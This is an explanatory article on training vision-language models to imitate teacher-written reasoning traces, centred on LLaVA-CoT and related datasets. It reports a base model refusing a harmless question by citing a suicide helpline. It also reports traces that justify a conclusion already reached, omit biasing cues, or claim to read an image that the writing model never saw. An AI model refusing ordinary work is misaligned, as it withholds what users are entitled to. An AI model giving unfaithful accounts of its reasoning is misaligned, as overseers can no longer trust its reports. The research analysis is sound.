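# Training vision-language models on reasoning written by other models: LLaVA-CoT and the risks of teacher-generated rationales

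## Vision-language models, written reasoning and training by imitation

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Given a picture and a question, it writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of these models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain-of-thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. One common way to train a model to do this is imitation. A stronger model, the teacher, writes explanations for a large set of images and questions, and developers train another model, the student, to reproduce them. These explanations are called teacher-generated rationales. The base model is the student before this training. The best-known example is *LLaVA-CoT* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher.

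It is an open question whether this training teaches the student to reason, to use abilities it already had, or only to produce text that looks like reasoning.

### How an image reaches a language model

A language model represents each token of text as a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding, and the layers of the network combine these vectors. Images have to be converted into a compatible form, so most open vision-language models add an image encoder and a small connector to the language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open model with about the simplest version of this design. Its encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors Z, and its connector, a trained matrix W, converts them into H = WZ, vectors of the same length as word embeddings. The language model takes these "visual tokens" as input alongside the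 question.

An image represented this way uses a fair number of tokens. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, compresses each 2×2 block of features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), but an 896×896-pixel image still becomes 784 tokens (*VTCBench*, 2025).

Meta's Llama models use a different design. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes extra "cross-attention" layers after every fourth ordinary attention layer, which give the text tokens access to the image vectors. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, which LLaVA-CoT took as its base, uses this design, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes. In both designs, every token the model writes, including the answer, can draw on the image directly, so the architecture doesn't force the answer to depend on the written reasoning.

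### Why early open models answered in a word or two

Vision-language models gave short answers mostly because the answers in their training data were short. LLaVA itself began with long replies. Liu and colleagues had a text-only GPT-4 write 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning answers from captions and object coordinates, without seeing the pictures. But the standard tests of the time required a word or a phrase, and developers added short-answer training sets to do well on them. In the follow-up to LLaVA, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that InstructBLIP, a rival model, replied "yes" when a user asked whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation. For their new model, LLaVA-1.5, they added an explicit request for a single word or phrase to the short-answer questions, which let the model keep the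 two styles apart. This did not add much reasoning to the training data. Open-ended conversations made up only about a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's visual training examples, according to *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025), and the rest had brief or restricted answers.

Short answers from human annotators can leave out the reasoning behind them. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how many foods a bar chart lists. A person counts the bars but writes only "14", so the dataset doesn't record the counting. The researchers tested whether a model could still learn the missing steps from such answers. Training on short answers, 26,000 of them from the chart benchmark ChartQA, raised accuracy on that benchmark by about three points when the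 model answered directly, but only from 71.2% to 71.8% when it wrote its reasoning first. Training on GPT-4o's reasoning traces for largely the same questions raised accuracy with written reasoning to 82.2%.

The baseline model, trained on just 450 examples to teach it the two formats, averaged 65.5% over eight benchmarks when it answered directly and 62.7% when it reasoned in writing. Written reasoning lowered its accuracy at first and helped only after training on the traces. The traces therefore carried something that the short answers lacked, but the 11-point gain on charts could have come from either better chart reading or practice at writing in a format the model had hardly used.

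### What supervised fine-tuning does

The usual tool for imitation is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model learns to predict a given target text token by token. Take an image I, a question q and a target text of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, made up of the trace and then the answer. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

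Here θ stands for the student's adjustable parameters and y_{<t} for the target tokens before position t. The student conditions on the image and the question but does not learn to predict them.

Suppose the image is a bar chart of a shop's umbrella sales, and the question is how many more umbrellas the shop sold in February than in March. The teacher wrote: "The February bar reaches 45. The March bar reaches 25. The difference is 45 − 25 = 20." It then gave the answer, 20. During training, the student receives the chart, the question and the words "The February bar reaches", and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "45" gets 0.2, this position adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. Training adjusts the parameters to raise that probability, and at 0.8 the position would add only about 0.22. The student then predicts the next token from text that includes the teacher's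 "45", even if it would have written a different number. The student can predict the final "20" by copying it from the teacher's reasoning a few tokens earlier.

The final answer is one of roughly thirty terms in the loss, and it has the same weight as the word "reaches". The loss on "45" depends only on the probability the student gives it, so a student that measures the bar and one that guesses from typical umbrella sales get the same loss if they give "45" the same probability. If the teacher had misread the bars as 55 and 35, the difference would still be 20. The trace would therefore pass a final-answer filter, a rule used in many projects that keeps a trace for training only if its last answer matches the reference answer. The student would then learn the misreadings along with the rest of the trace.

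Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text is a sampled form of distillation that takes less compute. In full distillation, the student matches the teacher's whole probability distribution at each token. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) replaces this comparison with the single token the teacher wrote, so each position contributes the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. The teacher's term does not depend on θ, so it does not affect training, and the remaining term is the loss above. This training is off-policy because the student learns from text that another process wrote, whereas on-policy training uses text the student wrote itself.

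The main on-policy alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term from *Tulu 3* (2024). The model writes its own attempts, a fixed rule checks the final answer, and correct attempts earn a reward. On the umbrella question, a student might write sixteen attempts, and training would make the ones that end in 20 more likely. The rule usually doesn't check the reasoning here either. The version for images in *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) compares only the boxed final answer with the reference, and *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a weight of 0.9 to a correct answer and 0.1 to correct formatting.

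The two methods differ in whose text the student learns from and in how much training signal each text provides. Imitation supplies a target at every token, but only for text the teacher wrote. A student that writes "The February bar reaches 54" at test time must continue from a sentence its training may never have covered, a mismatch known as exposure bias. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a target for each token, which aims to combine the advantages of both methods (*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, 2026). It is less clear how much exposure bias matters in practice. In the experiments in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), well-tuned off-policy training did about as well as on-policy training. Developers also combine the methods. Qwen3-VL, for example, went through supervised fine-tuning on long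 traces, then distillation from stronger teachers, then reinforcement learning.

### From human explanations to teacher-written ones

At first, people wrote the explanations. Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Learn to Explain*, released ScienceQA, a set of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from school science curricula. Nearly half come with an image and about 90% with a written explanation. Fine-tuning a language model to produce explanations as well as answers raised its accuracy by 3.99 points. The model gave its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not have affected that answer, and the improvement must have come from training.

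Putting the explanation before the answer was harder. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a small text-only model on the same questions, and its accuracy fell from 81.63% to 69.32% when it wrote the explanation first. Explaining afterwards gave 69.68%, so the earlier gain did not carry over to this model either. They then used one model to write the explanation and another to read it and answer. Without the image, this pair reached 78.57%. In a sample of 50 of its errors, 56% involved invented visual facts, such as which poles of two magnets faced each other. With image features, accuracy rose to 85.31%. This comparison is an ablation, which reruns an experiment with one component removed or changed to measure what it contributes, and it gives fairly direct evidence that the image helped.

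Meanwhile, researchers working only with text had begun to replace human-written explanations with model-written ones. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) took rationales from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and trained much smaller students to give the answer and, as a separate task, to give the rationale. A 770-million-parameter student trained on 80% of the available data beat PaLM on one benchmark. Again, the student benefited without having to write any reasoning at test time.

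*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) put the rationale before the answer, the order that later became standard for images, and examined the teacher's writing more closely. Of 100 rationales from GPT-3, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. SCOTT's own teacher was given the correct answer before writing, which makes its traces answer-conditioned, as opposed to the answer-blind traces of a teacher that is not given the answer.

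Some earlier methods used software tools to help produce rationales for images. For questions about scanned documents and charts, Zhu, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient End-to-End Visual Document Understanding with Rationale Distillation*, ran text recognition on each image and had a large language model reduce the result to the relevant evidence or a short program. They trained a student of 282 million parameters to write these rationales itself before answering. It scored 4.0 points higher on infographics and 4.6 higher on scanned documents than a student that only answered. They also trained it to answer correctly after reading faulty rationales from another student, a partial remedy for exposure bias. On the infographics development set, the student scored 41.3 with its own rationales and 48.1 with those produced by the tools, so its own rationales were a substantial source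 of error. In *Visual Program Distillation* (2023), a language model wrote programs that called specialist vision models, such as object detectors. The method kept programs that reached the labelled answer and rewrote their steps as prose for a vision-language model to imitate. A year later, LLaVA-CoT used no such tools and had GPT-4o write the whole trace.

### Four questions about a trace

A fluent trace with a correct final answer does not show that the model reached that answer by following the written steps. Four questions need separate answers: whether the answer is right, whether the steps are true, whether the image supports the steps (grounding), and whether the steps determined the answer. A trace is faithful if it reports what actually determined the model's answer.

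The umbrella chart is enough to pull these apart. The true readings are still 45 and 25, and the cases are invented.

| What happened | Answer right? | Steps true? | Image supports them? | Steps determined the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads 55 and 35, subtracts, and answers 20 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| It reads 45 and 25, gets 30 by bad subtraction, and answers 30 | No | No | Yes, for both readings | Yes |
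| It reads 45 and 25, writes that the difference is 20, and answers 25 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| It writes a perfect trace and answers 20, but would have answered 20 after any trace | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The picture cuts off the March bar; the model recalls 25 from a table in its training data and answers 20 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

For any two of the questions, the five cases include a trace that passes one and fails the other. The entries in the last column are assumed, because no reader could work them out from the text alone.

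Some of these cases occur in practice. When Zhang and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from their finished two-stage model, 6% followed a trace that was correct or empty. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a student can learn a shortcut from question to answer and treat the rationale as a separate writing task, in which case even a perfect trace has no effect on the answer. The fine-tuning loss permits this because it conditions the answer on the image, the question and every earlier token, and training can make the model rely on whichever of these predicts the answer best. By contrast, a common formalisation of step-by-step reasoning, used in the survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), makes the answer depend only on the last reasoning step.

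The four questions also require different evidence. Checking an answer takes only a reference answer, which is why benchmarks, final-answer filters and verifiable rewards usually go no further. To check truth and grounding, a judge must read each step and look at the picture. Testing faithfulness takes an experiment, such as changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. In the later sections, accuracy comparisons can therefore show that a student answers better, and audits can find false or ungrounded steps, but only interventions on the trace or its inputs can test whether the reasoning affected the answer.

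## LLaVA-CoT: how it was built and what its own tests show

Xu and colleagues designed LLaVA-CoT to correct two faults they saw in open vision-language models. The models began to answer before setting out the problem, and they often stated a conclusion early and then generated reasoning to support it. An early mistake tends to carry through the rest of the reply.

The remedy was to train a model to write in four stages. It outlines how it will approach the question (SUMMARY), describes the relevant parts of the image (CAPTION), works through the problem (REASONING), and gives the answer (CONCLUSION). Opening and closing tags mark each stage. Users are meant to see only the conclusion.

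### A dataset of 99,000 explanations

Few existing datasets contained reasoning of this kind, so the researchers had GPT-4o write it. They started with 99,000 question-answer pairs from ten public datasets. Some of the pairs had several rounds of questions.

| Source | Subject of the questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4V | Conversations with GPT-4V about images | 31,300 |
| ChartQA | Charts and graphs | 17,200 |
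| A-OKVQA | Pictures that call for outside knowledge | 16,100 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 11,400 |
| GeoQA+ | Geometry | 11,400 |
| ScienceQA | School science | 5,600 |
| DocVQA | Documents | 4,000 |
| PISC | Social relationships between people | 1,000 |
| CLEVR | Properties, positions and counts of simple 3D objects | 500 |
| CLEVR-Math | Arithmetic about such objects | 500 |

GPT-4o received the image, the question and the dataset's own answer, so these traces are answer-conditioned. In the prompt in their appendix, Xu and colleagues ask for all four stages in one reply and insist four times that the conclusion match the correct answer. They also ask GPT-4o to set out the steps it "would use to solve the problem based on the image". GPT-4o therefore had to write as if it were working out an answer it had already been given, and the prompt gave it no way to report that the image seemed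 to conflict with that answer.

The replies then went through two checks. One removed replies that broke the four-stage format. In the other, a language model compared the conclusion with the reference answer, without the image, the question or the other three stages, and rejected refusals and mismatches. This second check was weak because the model that wrote the replies had already been given the reference answer. Nothing in the pipeline checked whether the summary, caption or reasoning was accurate, so the umbrella trace that misreads 45 and 25 as 55 and 35 would have entered the training set.

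The reference answers in the largest source, ShareGPT4V, are less reliable than the term suggests, because GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, generated the conversations. For nearly a third of the data, the filter therefore measured agreement between two OpenAI models.

Showing GPT-4o the answers also changed which questions stayed in the training data. Without the answers, GPT-4o scores 84.7% on the AI2D test set, so it would presumably get a fair number of the AI2D training questions wrong too. The filter would have dropped most of those if GPT-4o hadn't seen the answers. LLaVA-CoT's pipeline could keep them, with explanations for answers that GPT-4o might not have reached on its own. GPT-4o's reading of the image is least trustworthy on these questions. A section below describes later experiments that measured how much harm showing the teacher the answer can do.

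### Training the student

Xu and colleagues built LLaVA-CoT by fine-tuning all the parameters of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, using supervised learning and no reinforcement learning. They made three passes through the data on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. They ran no validation during training.

After training, the model moved through the stages without any special prompt. In the 2025 conference version, Xu and colleagues report that they never saw it depart from the format. One would expect this of a model trained on 99,000 examples in that format, whatever else it learned from them.

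### What the traces added to plain answers

The main ablation compares four models on six benchmarks. MMStar, MMBench and MMVet cover general questions about images, MathVista covers mathematics, AI2D covers science diagrams, and HallusionBench tests whether visual illusions or language habits mislead a model. One model was trained on the datasets' original answers, without the GPT-4o text that the pipeline adds. Another was trained on the GPT-4o traces with the stage tags removed.

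| Model | MMStar | MMBench | MMVet | MathVista | AI2D | HallusionBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8 | 65.8 | 57.6 | 48.6 | 77.3 | 40.3 | 56.6 |
| Original answers | 54.3 | 76.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 81.2 | 42.9 | 59.0 |
| Traces without tags | 55.7 | 74.2 | 57.0 | 54.1 | 79.1 | 45.0 | 60.9 |
| Full method | 57.6 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 54.8 | 78.7 | 47.8 | 62.4 |

Training on the original answers alone raised the average by 2.4 points. This control shows how much a student can gain from new images and questions and from practice at answering in the expected form. Form mattered with this base model, as two replies that Xu and colleagues print as examples of poor reasoning show. In one, the model was asked what would happen next to a person in a picture, with crying as one of the options. It refused to answer and gave the number of a suicide helpline. In the other, it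 dismissed a question about toy vehicles as nonsensical. Training on short answers could plausibly fix both faults without teaching any reasoning.

Replacing the original answers with traces added another 1.9 points, and the tags added 1.5. This split depends heavily on MMVet, where detailed replies score higher. The model trained on the original answers scored 7.7 points below the base model on MMVet, probably because it had learned to be brief. On the other five benchmarks, the averages are 56.4 for the base model, 60.8 with the original answers, 61.6 with traces, and 62.8 with traces and tags. The original answers therefore account for about 70% of the full method's gain on those five, and the traces and tags together add only 2.0 points.

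Training on the original answers beat the full method by 2.5 points on AI2D and 1.2 on MMBench. The AI2D result is easy to explain, since more than a tenth of the training pairs came from that dataset and the student had already trained on the same kind of question with answers in the same form.

According to a note in the February 2025 version, the tests had used the wrong variant of the AI2D benchmark, and corrected scores would follow. The model's first release listed 85.7, so the 78.7 in the table is probably the corrected score. The correction lowered the six-benchmark average by 1.1 points, nearly as much as the whole effect of the tags.

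Xu and colleagues call the tags essential, but about three-quarters of the improvement over the base model remains without them. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the tags help partly by making the final answer easier for a scoring program to find.

### Where the improvement falls

MMStar sorts its questions by skill, and the researchers used this to ask whether the training had improved reasoning in particular.

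| Model | Coarse perception | Fine-grained perception | Instance reasoning | Logical reasoning | Mathematics | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.0 | 46.4 | 57.6 | 50.8 | 45.2 | 32.8 |
| Original answers | 68.4 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 52.0 | 51.6 | 40.0 |
| Traces without tags | 68.4 | 48.0 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 64.4 | 38.0 |
| Full method | 68.8 | 46.8 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 44.8 |

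Mathematics improved most, by 18.8 points, and most of that gain appears only when the student trains on traces. This is the best evidence in the ablation that written steps help. The tags made no difference to the mathematics gain. Logical reasoning also improved mainly with the traces, but training on the original answers gave the best result on instance reasoning, which concerns particular objects in the picture.

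The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which corresponds to 250 questions per skill, so the rise in fine-grained perception from 46.4 to 46.8 is one more correct answer. The tables give no error bars, but sampling error on 250 questions is about three points either way. Many of the smaller differences fall within that range, though the gain in mathematics is well outside it.

The student's perception score stayed flat even though it was trained across the whole dataset to write captions like those of GPT-4o, a model with better visual perception. It learned to produce the captions but got no better at questions that depend on small visual details. Xu and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the method mainly improves reasoning. It also means that the student completes the CAPTION stage with roughly the same visual perception it had before training, and any misreading there passes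 into the steps that follow.

The ablations change the format of the traces or remove them altogether, but none varies whether the steps are true. They therefore can't show whether a student trained on well-formatted four-stage traces with false captions would have scored much lower or almost the same.

### Is it distillation?

The ablation also does not show how much of the gain comes from transferring GPT-4o's ability to a smaller model and how much from the four-stage structure. The tags are the only part of the structure it tests separately, and the model trained without them still learned from GPT-4o's text.

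The student learned the structure from text that GPT-4o wrote, which makes this distillation in the technical sense. GPT-4o used a plan to write the caption, then used the caption to write the reasoning, and the student learned to reproduce the whole sequence.

Xu and colleagues compared LLaVA-CoT with other models on six benchmarks. They removed questions that test only perception or text reading from MMStar, MMBench and MMVet, and used the other three benchmarks in full. The base model averaged 56.9, LLaVA-CoT 63.1 and its teacher, GPT-4o, 71.8. GPT-4o also scored higher than LLaVA-CoT on every benchmark. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the base model and the teacher. These results are consistent with a student that absorbed only part of its teacher's ability, but also with one that learned to organise abilities it already had.

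Separating these possibilities would require changing the teacher and keeping everything else the same. If a weaker model, or even the base model itself, wrote four-stage traces for the same questions with the same reference answers, and the student improved just as much, the claim would look strong. A simpler test, missing from the main tables, would be to prompt the untrained base model to use the four stages. In LLaVA-CoT, the reference answers, GPT-4o's knowledge and the four-stage layout all changed together, and the ablation only partly separates their effects.

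### Searching over the stages

After training, the tags let a search procedure compare and replace individual stages of a reply. In the February 2025 version, the model wrote several candidates for each stage and judged them itself, two at a time. With two candidates per stage, this raised the six-benchmark average from 62.4 to 63.1.

For the conference version, Xu and colleagues replaced self-judgement with a separate reward model, InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, which scores how good a piece of text is. They also allowed the search to go back. The result is stage-wise retracing search, which Xu and colleagues set out in five steps. The numbers of candidates, survivors and permitted returns are adjustable. With four candidates, two survivors and at most three returns, chosen here as an illustration, it works as follows:

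1. The model writes four candidates for the current stage, and the reward model scores them.
2. The search checks whether at least one score exceeds a preset threshold.
3. If so, the two best candidates go forward, and the model continues each of them in two ways. The next stage again has four candidates.
4. If not, the search keeps the low-scoring candidates in reserve and returns to the previous stage. The model rewrites that stage and produces four new candidates for the current one. This repeats until a candidate passes or the search has gone back three times, and the two best candidates from the whole pool then go forward.
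5. After the last stage, the reply with the highest reward becomes the answer.

If all four attempts at the subtraction on the umbrella chart scored low, the search would have the model describe the bars again, on the assumption that it had misread them in its caption. Retracing starts only from the caption stage because the researchers found that the summaries were usually already good.

The search raised the average from 62.4 to 65.5, with the largest gain on MMStar (57.6 to 62.5) and the smallest on HallusionBench (47.8 to 49.1). On MMStar, the researchers also compared it with two simpler methods that used the same reward model: best-of-N search, which generates several complete replies and picks one, and a stage-by-stage search that never goes back. Both stopped improving after about 10,000 seconds of computing, while the retracing search kept improving, so being able to revise an earlier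 stage seems useful.

However, the gain doesn't show what fine-tuning taught the student. Xu and colleagues describe retracing as self-reflection, but the signal that something has gone wrong comes from a separately trained reward model. The gain was much smaller when LLaVA-CoT judged its own stages. The outside judge may explain part of the difference, but the later search also differed in that it could return to an earlier stage. The reward model works without a reference answer, so it can score a well-written caption higher than a true one.

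The conference version is inconsistent about whether the main ablation already includes this search. The caption of the ablation table describes the model that scored 62.4 as using retracing at test time. But a later table lists 62.4 as the score before the search and 65.5 as the score with it, and the text describes the corresponding MMStar score of 57.6 as a result without any test-time scaling. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because the February 2025 version, which did not yet include retracing, reported the same 62.4. If the caption were right, the ablation would have compared one model that used the search with three that did not.

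The best-known comparison in the work also depends on the search. Xu and colleagues report that LLaVA-CoT surpasses GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two closed models current in 2024. On the narrower benchmark set, those models average 63.8 and 63.6. LLaVA-CoT scores 63.1 without the search and 66.3 with it, so it overtakes them only with the extra computation and the second model. Without the search, it also scores below Qwen2-VL-7B, a smaller open model from the same year, which averages 65.9. The comparison dated quickly. *Corvid* (2025) reports better overall results on the same six benchmarks than LLaVA-CoT and other models of similar size trained to reason in writing.

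### Reading the printed outputs

Benchmark scores don't settle whether the stages contribute to the model's answers. The few outputs that Xu and colleagues chose to print offer a first look. They can't give an error rate, but they show what the format permits.

In one of them, the trace lets a reader check the answer from start to finish, as it should. The question asks for the shear modulus (a measure of stiffness) of a polymer block between two plates. The caption lists the block's length as 400 mm, its height as 200 mm and its width as 100 mm. In its reasoning, the model multiplies length by width to get the area, divides the 2 mm displacement by the height, and arrives at 5 MPa, the option given in the conclusion. Every number in the calculation appears earlier in the trace or in the question. The base model mixed up the dimensions and got 20 MPa.

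The next example asks for the total price of a bottle of Merlot and a bottle of Cabernet in a picture of three bottles. The caption lists the Merlot at $139.99 and the Cabernet at $109.99. Without the early version of the search, the model repeats both prices in its reasoning and says that adding them will give the total, but stops before adding them. It then concludes 149.99, although the sum is 249.98. With the search, the model adds the prices in its reasoning and gives the same total in its conclusion.

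Xu and colleagues attribute the error to guessing, because the reasoning never reached a total and the model had to invent one in the conclusion. They may be right, but the model's output is also consistent with a failed attempt to add the prices in one step, since 149.99 differs from the true total only in its first and last digits. In that case the written prices did influence the answer, and the model skipped the step where writing would have helped most.

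The way the data were made might encourage this kind of leap. GPT-4o always had the answer when it wrote the reasoning, so the reasoning could stop before reaching a result and the trace would still pass both checks. A student model trained on such traces would also learn to stop early, but it wouldn't be given the answer. Nobody has shown that this caused the wine error, and finding out would require counting unfinished calculations in the training data.

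The problem in the parking example is harder to spot because Xu and colleagues present the example as a success. The question is which numbered space a red car occupies. The summary outlines a plan to check the markings, and the caption mentions white lines and visible numbers on the ground. According to the reasoning, the numbers closest to the car will identify the space, and the car "aligns with one of these numbered spots". The conclusion is 31, although none of the earlier stages gives a specific number.

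The same three stages could come before any other number for any other car park. If 31 is correct, the model most likely read it from the image while writing the conclusion, which the architecture allows. The earlier stages may still have helped by directing the model to the right part of the image, but they did not supply the answer, and a reader can't use them to check it. The base model answered 17 to the same question, but it stated its reading in the first step and then repeated it in three more.

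A portrait gives a similar result. When a user asks for a short introduction to the man in the picture, LLaVA-CoT names Galileo. The reasoning trace bases this on a white beard and the style of the clothes, which would fit many portraits, and refers to associating these features with historical records, though the model had no records to consult. It probably recognised the picture as a whole, and the reasoning reads like a justification added to that recognition. The four stages were supposed to stop the model from reaching a conclusion first and justifying it afterwards, but it seems to have done so here and simply written the justification before the conclusion.

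Even the paper's opening example contains an error. The task is to count the objects left after removing the tiny shiny balls and the purple objects from a scene. The caption mentions small shiny green "spheres", but the reasoning counts only one. It starts from a total of ten objects, which the caption never gives, and reaches 8, the answer that Xu and colleagues present as correct. Either the subtraction is wrong, or the caption is wrong about the spheres and the reasoning departed from it. The tags separate the caption from the reasoning, but nothing in the training made the two agree. The stages also don't reliably show what influenced an answer. In later tests with biasing cues, LLaVA-CoT left those cues out of its reasoning.

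## How training traces are produced, and what each method lets through

LLaVA-CoT used one teacher that saw the correct answers. Other projects withhold the answer, replace the image with a description, or use several teachers. These methods differ in which mistakes a final-answer filter misses.

| Method | What the writer of the trace receives | What decides whether the trace stays |
|---|---|---|
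| Expanding a short answer | Image, question and reference answer | Its last answer matches the reference |
| Describing the image first | Question and a text description of the image | A language model judges the steps and the answer |
| Sampling repeatedly | Image and question | A rule and a language model check the last answer |
| Escalating to stronger teachers | Image and question, if weaker models have failed | A language model checks mainly the answer, then a score picks one trace |

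### Expanding a short answer

In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues used a method like LLaVA-CoT's at about twice the scale. GPT-4o wrote 193,000 explanations for questions from nine datasets. The largest groups were scanned documents (37,300), geometry (30,300), text in photographs (29,700) and charts (26,000). A typical explanation was about 100 tokens long, while the original answers were usually under five.

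The prompt called the human annotator's answer a reference and told GPT-4o to write its own solution and not to mention that its answer matched the reference. GPT-4o was freer to disagree than it was under LLaVA-CoT's prompt, and when it sometimes did, the researchers dropped the example. They print four of these cases, and in all four GPT-4o was right and the annotator was wrong. In one, a photograph shows the sign of a dentist named Dr. Eng, but the annotator had recorded that Dr. Eng works on hearts. In another, the question asks for the combined earnings of two films, but the annotator had entered the figure for a third.

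Dropping those examples did no harm beyond losing some good traces. The damage occurs when GPT-4o accepts a wrong annotation. It then writes an explanation that leads to the wrong answer, and the example stays because the two answers match. The printed cases show that the source datasets contain wrong annotations, but not how often GPT-4o accepted one.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA model on these explanations. Before this training, the model often ignored the instruction to reason first, and either refused or answered before explaining. Training on the 450 formatting examples alone raised its average accuracy with written reasoning from 48.7% to 58.4% across eleven benchmarks. Much of its apparent weakness at reasoning was therefore a failure to produce the expected format.

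On the eight main benchmarks, the formatted baseline scored 62.7% with written reasoning. Training on traces raised accuracy to 73.2%, and including the short answers in the training data as well raised it to 74.4%. Seven of the eight benchmarks use datasets that also supplied training questions, which makes large gains easier. On charts, the student reached 83.0%, close to the 84.7% that GPT-4o scored with written reasoning.

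Training on traces also improved the student's performance when it answered directly, without writing out the steps, from 65.5% to 69.7%. On scanned documents, its direct answers were 81.2% correct, against 78.0% for a model trained on short answers alone. Perhaps it learned from the explanations where on a page to look. Zhang and colleagues also report a significant improvement from fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, with almost no GPT-4o text. This suggests that the student already had some of these abilities.

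### Using the short answers again as a reward

The same short answers can also serve as a reward. Zhang and colleagues had the fine-tuned student write 32 attempts at each question and compared each final answer with the annotation. They kept questions where 25% to 85% of attempts were right, then randomly paired right attempts with wrong ones, up to three pairs per question. This produced 64,800 pairs: 24,500 from charts, 22,000 from mathematics and 18,300 from A-OKVQA.

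They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. Let y⁺ be the attempt with the right answer and y⁻ the one with the wrong answer. For any attempt y, let r(y) be the change in its log-probability since the start of this training:

$$r(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid I, q) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I, q)$$

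$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big)$$

Here p_ref is the student before preference training, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start, neither attempt's log-probability has changed, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the right attempt's log-probability by 5 and lowers the wrong one's by 5, the loss falls to about 0.31.

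Average accuracy with written reasoning rose from 74.4% to 75.3%, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. Training on an existing set of 80,000 preference pairs, built to reduce invented visual details, raised the average only to 74.6%. The researchers found it crucial to cut each attempt off at 90 tokens. A typical explanation is slightly longer than that, so the cut probably removes the final answer from many pairs, and training then acts on the steps before it.

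Like the filter, the reward doesn't detect misreadings that still lead to the right answer, so training can make them more likely. The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions. A-OKVQA offers four options, so a student that guesses gets about a quarter of its attempts right. That is just enough for the question to enter the preference data, where the attempts labeled right and wrong then differ only by luck.

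A reward based only on answers can still sometimes teach a model to avoid a false step. Zhang and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after preference training, on attempts at a chart and a science diagram. After training, the model gave markedly lower probability to misreading "Lamb" as "Beef" and to a statement that the wrong side of the moon was lit. Over many pairs, misreadings are more common in attempts that fail, and the model can learn from that difference.

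### Describing the image to a text-only model

In early 2025, the best open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, could not take images. *R1-Onevision* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) worked around this by turning each picture into text. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions in a form suited to the image. A table became comma-separated values, a circuit became code for a circuit simulator, and a flowchart became diagram code. For photographs, an object detector added the coordinates of the main objects, and a text-recognition program extracted any writing. DeepSeek-R1 then received the description and the question and wrote the trace. The dataset has about 155,000 examples.

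DeepSeek-R1 wrote its traces without the reference answer, but also without the image, and the pipeline hides that it worked from a description. Yang and colleagues prompted it to act as if it could see the picture and banned phrases such as "based on the caption". A second pass rewrote any that remained, so that "based on the description" became "the image shows". GPT-4o then checked that each trace's steps were correct and relevant and that its answer was consistent with the reference. It also had to reject traces that relied on a description instead of the image, but all of them did, so it could only apply this rule to their wording.

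An error in the description can easily pass through all these steps. Suppose GPT-4o misreads the umbrella sales as 55 and 35. DeepSeek-R1 subtracts correctly and gets 20, and the finished trace states that the image shows 55 umbrellas in February. The judge would need to see the chart to catch the error, but the printed prompt for this step includes the reference answer and the trace, not the image. The student then trains on the real chart together with a claim about it from a model that never saw it. The student also learns the trace's wording, which presents the figure as read directly from the image, although DeepSeek-R1 took it from GPT-4o's description.

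Yang and colleagues open their paper with a problem that DeepSeek-R1 gets wrong because GPT-4o's description of the picture is incomplete. They used much the same pair of models to write their training data. The filter should remove many such failures, because a missing detail usually leads to a wrong answer.

Training on the traces alone did little to improve the student's scores. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and its score on the competition problems of MathVision rose from 25.4 to 26.3, a difference of about three questions out of 304. Its score on the diagram problems of MathVerse fell from 43.6 to 43.4, and on a version with the whole question drawn inside the image it rose from 38.2 to 39.7. The researchers call the improvement significant, but the reinforcement learning that followed produced the larger gains on the first two tests.

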